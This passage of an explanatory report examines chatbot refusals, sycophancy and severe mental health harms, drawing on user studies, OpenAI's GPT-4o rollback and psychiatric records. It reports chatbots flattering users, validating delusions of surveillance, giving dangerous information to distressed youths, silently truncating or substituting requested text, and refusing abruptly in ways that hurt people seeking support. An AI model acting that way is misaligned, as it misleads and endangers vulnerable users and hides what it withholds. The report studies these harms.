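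The practitioners were at least as worried about some of the answers as about the refusals. One chatbot gave the locations of high bridges to a young person who had just failed a test, and another suggested gifts that a 14-year-old could give a 33-year-old partner. In the replies they liked, the chatbot instead asked for more context, explained the danger in terms a child could understand and directed the child to a trusted person. This is expert opinion about single, invented exchanges, and the practitioners sometimes disagreed about the same reply. It gives a good reason to stop counting every refusal as a success, but it doesn't show how often refusals hurt children.

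Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and 21 mental health professionals. Participants rated the psychological effect of refusals in several scenarios, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals averaged 4.07, both close to neutral, although individual ratings varied widely. Participants also expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49).

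Follow-up interviews with six users and ten professionals help explain the spread. One user felt ashamed the first time a chatbot declined to discuss something. Another mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. When the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice, he began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A third, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry and sad and felt he was "losing a friend", but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. A fourth came to accept that the machine was trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me".

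The professionals generally wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human care, because they thought the alternative was too unpredictable. But one said that a bare crisis number could make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them". Another said that her own clients may feel betrayed if she has to escalate a suicide risk, but she can try to rebuild the relationship afterwards. She doubted that a chatbot could.

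Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term *abrupt refusal secondary harm* for this kind of damage, meaning psychological harm caused when a chatbot suddenly ends an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They argue mainly by analogy with therapy, where ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment. Their paper is a viewpoint, and its one case is an anonymised social media post. The interviews make the idea more credible, but none of this work estimates how often a refusal leads to lasting injury.

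Such injuries would be hard to find. Everyone involved can see the refusal, but if the person closes the app and tells nobody, the company has only a record of a conversation that ended when its safeguard worked as intended. A test that rewards refusals would score that conversation as a success. Harm from refusals is therefore hard to observe in much the same way as harm from flattery, and a comparison that counted only harm from flattery would favour a chatbot that turned away everyone in distress.

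The wording of a refusal may matter as much as the decision to refuse. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the replies. About 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the request being harmful or wrong, and only 6% cited the model's own rules. Even in refusals about suicide or self-harm, about 40% presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0% to 4% by early 2026. Li and colleagues didn't test how users felt about these refusals, but people who are thinking about self-harm may already be ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

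Developers can change the wording of refusals fairly easily. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to refuse supportively, with a self-help step and details of professional services. Its average score for refusal quality rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. Another model did the scoring, after the researchers compared its ratings of 50 answers with those of two people. The instructions explicitly asked for two of the four things scored, psychological grounding and referral to outside help, so some of the improvement shows only that the model followed instructions. Many of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed found generic referrals dismissive. One said he had a computer and a telephone and already knew he could see a doctor.

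### When safeguards become harder to see

Instead of refusing openly, companies can also give a safe completion or reroute the request to another model, as Anthropic did with some requests to Claude Fable 5. Either way, the user gets an answer. Anthropic disclosed the switch, but if a company doesn't, the user may notice only a change in tone or quality.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system for tracking such changes from outside. Every two weeks it asked models to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues. From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%. Dai and colleagues say this confirms that OpenAI was moving away from outright refusals.

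Their own breakdown suggests that nearly all of the fall in the refusal rate came from fewer refusals over text length, which have little to do with safety. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5.

The form of the replies did change. GPT-5 often offered a neutral summary, or a version without the graphic passages. In other replies, a model agreed to repeat the whole text but stopped partway through. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan in one test, DeepSeek's model instead produced text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues call such strategies deceptive. That seems fair for the Taiwan reply, but less fair for a summary that the model labels as a summary.

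These replies are also harder to count. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, the researchers had to write almost entirely new rules for recognising refusals. They left the subtler kinds out of their automatic monitoring because finding them meant reading hundreds of replies by hand. A journalist with a few screenshots would be even less likely to spot them.

Models still refuse openly, at least when requests are plainly harmful. In the replies that Li and colleagues classified, 90% of refusals were explicit, although 39% also supplied some safer information. Training may have helped to keep refusals visible. The six reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal styles, and the nine chatbot models they tested seldom used it. OpenAI's safe-completion training, by contrast, discourages bare refusals by giving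 them little reward.

As companies adopt these methods at different speeds, refusals become a worse guide to safety. In the earlier invented example, Model A refused 2% of harmless requests and the more dangerous Model B refused 0.5%, so one refusal moved the odds to 4:1 in favour of A. If A's developer turns three-quarters of those refusals into safe completions, A also refuses 0.5%, and a refusal no longer helps anyone tell the models apart. If the developer converts nine-tenths instead, A refuses only 0.2%, and a refusal makes it 71% likely that the user has B. Neither model's rate of severe harm has changed, but anyone who still believed that refusals were a sign of caution would now prefer B, the more dangerous model.

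Users may not object to losing the signal that something was withheld. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal with an explanation, even though partial compliance gave no hint that anything was missing. A more experienced user told Tang and colleagues that she preferred hard refusals because she could at least tell from them that something she had written had set off the system. Soft refusals had seemed gentler at first, but she came to think of them as "camouflaged". A safe completion could give her the same information by stating what it omits, though that might bring back some of the annoyance it was meant to avoid.

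## Why do users often fail to notice harmful flattery?

An experienced user may sense that a safe completion has left something out, but flattery gives users the answer they were hoping for, so nothing seems missing. Flattery also doesn't have to sound like praise. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), someone who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed asked a chatbot whether that was wrong. The chatbot replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. This excuses two years of lying, but it never tells the user they were right, and a counsellor might say something similar.

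### How often chatbots take the user's side

The exchange comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science* of *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms users' actions or self-image and not just their stated beliefs. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the reply both contradicts and flatters the user, and fact-checking is little help with it.

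Cheng and colleagues sent 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The prompts came from three collections:

- 3,027 were requests for personal advice.
- 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In all of these, the readers had ruled against the writer.
- 6,560 were statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

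On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, because it combines gaps of 48 points on the advice requests and 51 points on the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design. Humans endorsed the user in 39% of the advice cases, so the models' rate would be about 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, for which there was no human comparison.

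These rates count only replies that clearly took a side, which the typical model did for 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Chatbots usually side with the user when they take a side, but the rates don't mean that they endorse nearly everyone who asks for advice.

### Worse judgement, better ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum, where readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. They saw a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's actions. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. In all three, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were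 to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The table shows how the average ratings differed between people who got sycophantic replies and people who didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
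| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, people who read sycophantic replies felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who read non-sycophantic ones. The tone of the reply and its supposed source made no significant difference to either judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

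Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. According to Stanford, they rated both kinds of AI as equally objective, and often described the sycophantic one as "fair" or "honest". Those who thought the AI was more objective were more affected by its flattery.

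The experiments had no neutral condition. For the imagined dilemmas, the researchers told the comparison model to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them more certain. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result is a reason to be cautious about how much damage a single flattering conversation does.

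The experiments show that people can give higher marks to advice that has made their judgement worse. The harm they found, such as participants becoming slightly less apologetic, is much milder than a psychotic episode, which no ethical experiment could try to cause.

### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider people *disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

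A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values or what they did next. The researchers therefore measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning the risk that a conversation would have such an effect. It takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion potential** arises when a conversation could give the user a distorted picture of the world.
- **Value judgement distortion potential** arises when the user hands moral judgements over to the AI.
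- **Action distortion potential** arises when the user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild, validating a questionable belief would be moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information would be severe. Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two types were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

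"Severe" describes the transcript here, not an injury. Sharma and colleagues compare potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor never abuses it. A user might read a reply confirming a government plot and dismiss it. The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a probable lower bound, since people can act on a belief without telling the chatbot. But even a person who sends an angry message because of a false belief has not necessarily come to severe harm.

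The grading was also imprecise. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the model could confuse moderate with severe every time and still meet that standard. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

Some of the severe conversations resemble the invented example about licence plates. In one group, the chatbot treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Users asked whether they were crazy and took each reassurance as further evidence. Across conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the model validated users' existing beliefs far more often than it invented facts. Most users who acted on such beliefs continued to express belief in them rather than regret.

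To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average.

The ratings were more mixed when the potential harm seemed to have occurred. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average, while those in which users had acted against their own values scored well below it. Some of these users had sent a message the AI had written and then complained that "it wasn't me". The low scores are partly a result of how the researchers identified such cases, since they looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. Still, the contrast suggests that whether ratings reflect harm can depend on whether users recognise it.

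### What a thumbs-up measures

Ratings could fail to reveal a severe harm because it is rare. Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot over 10 million conversations each, and users rate every conversation. The new version flatters more, and approval rises from 80% to 82%, an extra 200,000 thumbs-ups. Severe harms rise from one to ten, as in the invented example of replacing Model A with Model B. Even if all nine additional victims gave a thumbs-down, nobody would notice their ratings in the total.

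The problem is worse if the victims enjoyed the conversation, as the man with the licence plates did. Their ratings would then be among the additional thumbs-ups, and the company would count all nine severely harmed users as satisfied. Collecting more ratings would make rare harms easier to detect, but not if the people harmed give positive ratings. Users are also unlikely to change a rating if the harm comes weeks later.

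Most users never leave a rating, and those who do are a self-selected group. Suppose 1,000 people have a flattering conversation, which pleases 600 of them and makes 400 uneasy. If 3% of the pleased users and 1% of the uneasy ones leave a rating, the result is 18 thumbs-ups and 4 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 82%. If those percentages are reversed, approval is 33%, even though the conversations and the users' feelings are the same.

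Sharma and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they found that disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025. They couldn't tell whether the models had changed, users had become more willing to confide in them, or different people had started leaving ratings. They also point out that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less flattering conversation. People who come looking for agreement may rate more generously when they get it. The above-average approval is therefore evidence that many users don't mind these conversations, but it doesn't prove that the flattery caused the higher ratings.

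If a company trains on such ratings, adding a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers doesn't necessarily correct the error. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as those picked without the reward model.

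### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into the problem with approval data in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the most detailed account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

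Before the release, both the offline evaluations (tests on prepared prompts) and the small user trial had given good results. The trial measured how users rated the new version, which answers they preferred and how much they used it, all of which indicate whether people like a model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users could pass them.

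The warning from expert testers was vague. Some worried more about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, and their impressions conflicted with encouraging numbers. OpenAI released the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

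The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

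People can notice flattery, as they did after a ChatGPT update. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to praise virtually any idea uncritically and that users had described it supporting delusions and destructive plans. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, and the fault became obvious within days of the update reaching them all.

A model can do well with test users and then provoke many complaints. The average rating can rise while a large minority becomes unhappy, and praise that is pleasant once may grate by the tenth time. Regular users could also compare the update with the ChatGPT they had used a week earlier, but someone who starts with an agreeable chatbot can't make that comparison.

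Withdrawing the update did not rid GPT-4o of sycophancy. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time before the release, and the model is also at issue in later lawsuits over suicides and delusions. The quick withdrawal shows that a sudden increase in flattery is easy to notice, but it is poor evidence that users would object to a level they were used to.

Comments collected in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) suggest how users detect flattery. Some ChatGPT users became suspicious when replies kept opening with words such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic". Others checked the answers against books, search engines or other chatbots, and one pretended to be a different person to see whether the reply would change. Because these users had noticed the problem, their comments don't show how many others missed it.

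### Can people detect subtler flattery?

People generally recognise heavy flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people written accounts of conflicts with AI replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Participants rated the more flattering replies as more sycophantic. They trusted the AI most and thought it most competent when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive, and both ratings fell when the praise became excessive. One exception was personal relationships, where people found the most extreme flattery warmer than the level below it.

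Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, got a less reassuring result when people talked to a chatbot themselves. They used instructions to create one "objective" and two sycophantic versions of a model, and compared these with the default version. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%.

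In a separate study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the default one (3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26). The default and most sycophantic versions got similar ratings, although the most sycophantic one gave in far more easily. Participants may have disliked the objective version's manner, because its instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree. They also never saw the accuracy test. But a company with only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the default version to the most sycophantic one, and some reason to avoid the objective one.

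People may miss sycophancy even when it hurts their performance on a measurable task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with limited experience to repair faulty machine-learning programs. Each student used two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The programs improved only with the correcting chatbot, yet the students rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

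In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students described no difference related to sycophancy. Many had noticed that the answers differed but blamed themselves, for example for asking the sycophantic chatbot uninformed questions. One student gave the correcting chatbot a low mark for reliability because the student still believed the misconception it had corrected. The students did report more progress and more alternative ideas with the correcting chatbot, so they had some awareness of the difference. With only 24 students, the study could have missed modest differences in the other ratings.

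Flattery is particularly hard to spot when everything the chatbot writes is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as biased selection of the evidence people see, whereas hallucination introduces falsehoods. In its experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers by looking at sequences that fitted it. Of those who saw random examples, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among those who got examples from an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like one that researchers had told to confirm whatever the user suspected. A user could check each of its examples, find them all correct and become more confident in the wrong rule.

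More time with a sycophantic chatbot doesn't seem to make people suspicious. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The chatbot users discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful, and increasingly felt that it understood them. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. When 500 others tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful.

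### Noticing may not be enough

If people overlook flattery, companies could warn them about it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with 2,610 people, who talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being, a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, or no banner.

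Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People also felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a warning. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 standard deviations were too small to matter, and their results don't rule out a slightly larger reduction in how right people felt. The warnings might therefore help a little with this, but they clearly had more effect on people's opinion of the chatbot.

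Other evidence suggests that people can correct for flattery without a warning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to make decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then consulted a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their side than against it. Among those who consulted it, the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among those who had no chatbot. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

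The researchers' explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the rest of the reply. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and its advice did less to bring the two groups together. People who used AI at least once a week moved further towards the other side than people who used it less often, which fits the idea that they had learned to discount flattery.

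This is reassuring for ordinary decisions, where even a sycophantic reply usually includes some arguments against the user's view. The groups moved closest together when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments opposed the user's view. But in the conversations about surveillance and persecution that Sharma and colleagues describe, the chatbot rarely or inconsistently questioned the user's story. Even a user who knew to discount the flattery would have learned little else from those replies.

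## How common are severe mental health harms, and do chatbots cause them?

User ratings can't show how many people chatbots harm, because people can give a thumbs-up to a conversation that is feeding a delusion. Published figures on mental health measure at least four different things, and people often quote one as though it were another.

Suppose the man with the licence plates tells the chatbot that his employer is having him followed. His message is a *distress signal*, meaning words that suggest a mental health emergency, whatever its cause. If the chatbot agrees with him, its response is unsafe. If he then stops sleeping and loses his job, he has got worse. The chatbot caused this decline if he would have stayed well, or been less ill, without it.

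None of these implies the next. A chatbot can respond sensibly to a frightened person, a user can be unharmed by a terrible answer, and people become psychotic for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

### Distress signals among ChatGPT users

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a post from 27 October 2025. They are estimates of *prevalence*, the share of users or messages in which something occurs during a stated period. The numbers of people below are based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

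| Signal | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users showed more than one kind of signal, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a correct yearly total either, because the same person may show signs in many weeks.

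The Australian Psychological Society's headline, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, is reasonable for a report on distress signals, but a hurried reader could take it for a count of people ChatGPT has harmed. People with schizophrenia use chatbots, so OpenAI would find signals like these even if ChatGPT had never hurt anyone. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether "AI psychosis" is a distinct illness, notes that the 0.07% could represent psychosis in general or delusions associated with AI.

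OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable. A future fall from 0.07% to 0.05% could mean that fewer people were in crisis, or that OpenAI had narrowed its definition. The company does not seem to have published newer estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures, and researchers were still citing the old ones in October 2026. At the 0.07% rate, 900 million weekly users would include 630,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

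Before OpenAI published its October post, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, called for more disclosure but warned that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company" (quoted in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). Raicu notes that OpenAI used the post's subtitle to announce a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. Georgetown Law (2025) objected to occasional blog posts with "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" and wanted data that would let the public see whether harms were falling. These are good reasons to want an outside check, but they don't show that OpenAI's estimates are too low. OpenAI also disclosed that a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning, which a company that cared only about publicity might have withheld.

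### How often the responses are unsafe

The 65–80% reduction describes ChatGPT's replies, not its users' mental health. OpenAI estimated how often an updated GPT-5 and the 15 August 2025 version each broke the company's rules for sensitive conversations in live traffic. It did not publish either failure rate. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different numbers of people receiving dangerous answers.

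OpenAI published scores on tests it designed to be difficult. In more than 1,000 conversations related to psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of replies that followed its rules rose from 27% to 92%. The company cautioned that error rates on these tests don't represent those in ordinary traffic.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people who each labelled half the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. The agreement rate does not measure how accurately OpenAI identifies users in distress, because the clinicians were rating replies.

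Outsiders can also test chatbots' replies. According to The Washington Times (2026), a team of psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. All the versions they tested had high rates of inappropriate responses to the psychotic statements, and the free version was the most likely to affirm them. To estimate how many unsafe responses ChatGPT gives, the team would also need to know how often people write such messages. As in the Claude conversation study, that estimate would still not show how many injuries resulted.

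### Why most alarms can be false

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, suggest psychosis or mania. Because these messages are so rare, even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the ones it flags.

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real emergencies it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of ordinary messages it correctly ignores. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity checks a million messages, 100 of which come from real emergencies. It catches 90 of those and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 ordinary messages, or about 1,000. Only 90 of its 1,090 alarms are right, which is about 8%. If p is the prevalence, the general formula is:

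share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If half the messages were real emergencies, 99.9% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Developers who test a detector on messages with a high share of emergencies can therefore overestimate how often its alarms will be right in ordinary use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), which introduces a crisis detector from the health company Verily, addresses this by projecting what share of alarms would be correct if emergencies were more or less common.

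OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. The post does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its own system. When an alarm could lead to action, people can check it first. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that may notify a friend or relative if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Reviewers can remove false alarms, but they can't find emergencies that the automated systems missed.

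False alarms also distort estimates of prevalence. Someone who simply counted the alarms in the example would report a prevalence of 0.109%, about 11 times the true figure. Analysts who know how accurate the detector is can correct for this:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the right values, the formula gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the analysts believe the specificity is 99.9% when it is really 99.89%, they will get 2.1 in 10,000. If it is really 99.91%, their estimate will be slightly below zero. OpenAI may have made this kind of correction, but it hasn't explained how, so its figure of 560,000 people could be far too high or far too low.

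### Counting patients who got worse

Medical records come closer to counting people who got worse, because a clinician has at least met the patient. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents, using a method that Petrova (2026) describes in *AI and mental health*. The search covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. Searching for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT turned up 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

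They identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. Delusions had worsened in 11. Six either had suicidal thoughts that a chatbot seemed to have worsened or had asked one about ways to injure themselves. Five with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories. The notes also recorded apparently constructive uses. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company, and 20 for practical tasks.

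Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania, but the match is a coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients over nearly three years whose notes suggest that a chatbot harmed them, while OpenAI's is the share of ChatGPT users in one week whose messages suggest psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT made it worse.

The Danish figure isn't a reliable rate even for psychiatric patients. Clinicians there don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers could find a case only if it came up and somebody wrote it down. Their search would also have missed notes that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. Many of the 54,000 patients may never have used a chatbot, which would make the rate among users higher. But if a clinician wrongly blamed a chatbot, the count would be too high. Dividing by the 126 patients with a relevant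 note would be no better, since staff have more reason to write down a disturbing conversation than an ordinary one.

In *New research*, Aarhus University's press release about the study, Østergaard says "we are only seeing the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that the records miss many harmful cases, but they also miss helpful uses, and nobody knows how many of either there are. The number of notes about harmful use rose over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

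According to the press release, the study does not document a direct causal relationship. But the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the study as part of an event in which chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, used a narrower definition of harm. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related terms, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI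 but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something neutral.

The Danish rate is about five times as high, but most of that difference may come from the definition, since the 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions were 0.02% of the total. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. These figures aren't comparable, because theirs covers patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's cover one week's users and a share of messages.

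A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after sustained conversations with AI. Her account appears in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, which summarises what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the *New York Times*. If one clinician saw seven such patients in a year, 28 cases in the whole medical centre's records may be a serious undercount, though some clinicians see far more psychosis than others.

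People who never see a psychiatrist don't appear in such records. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Raters with clinical experience identified delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those they found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of all reports described social isolation, 17% described the loss of a job and four described a suicide.

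Everyone in this sample had come forward to report harm, so the sample can't show how common harm is, as Morrin and colleagues emphasise. The accounts were unverified and often short. The raters' agreement on whether delusions were present scored 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The head of the Human Line Project is a co-author, and OpenAI has funded unrelated work by two of the researchers, so any conflicts of interest could bias the findings in either direction.

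The reports show why surveying only users might miss severe harm. People other than the user mentioned a loss of insight, where someone who is ill doesn't realise it, 38 percentage points more often than users did. Morrin and colleagues suggest that reduced insight may stop people from recognising or reporting their own delusions. They also acknowledge that relatives may be more likely to report the most severe or conspicuous cases.

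### Cause, contributor or coincidence

When someone who uses a chatbot heavily becomes psychotic, the chatbot may have started the illness, made it worse or played no part in it. The illness may also have led to the heavy use.

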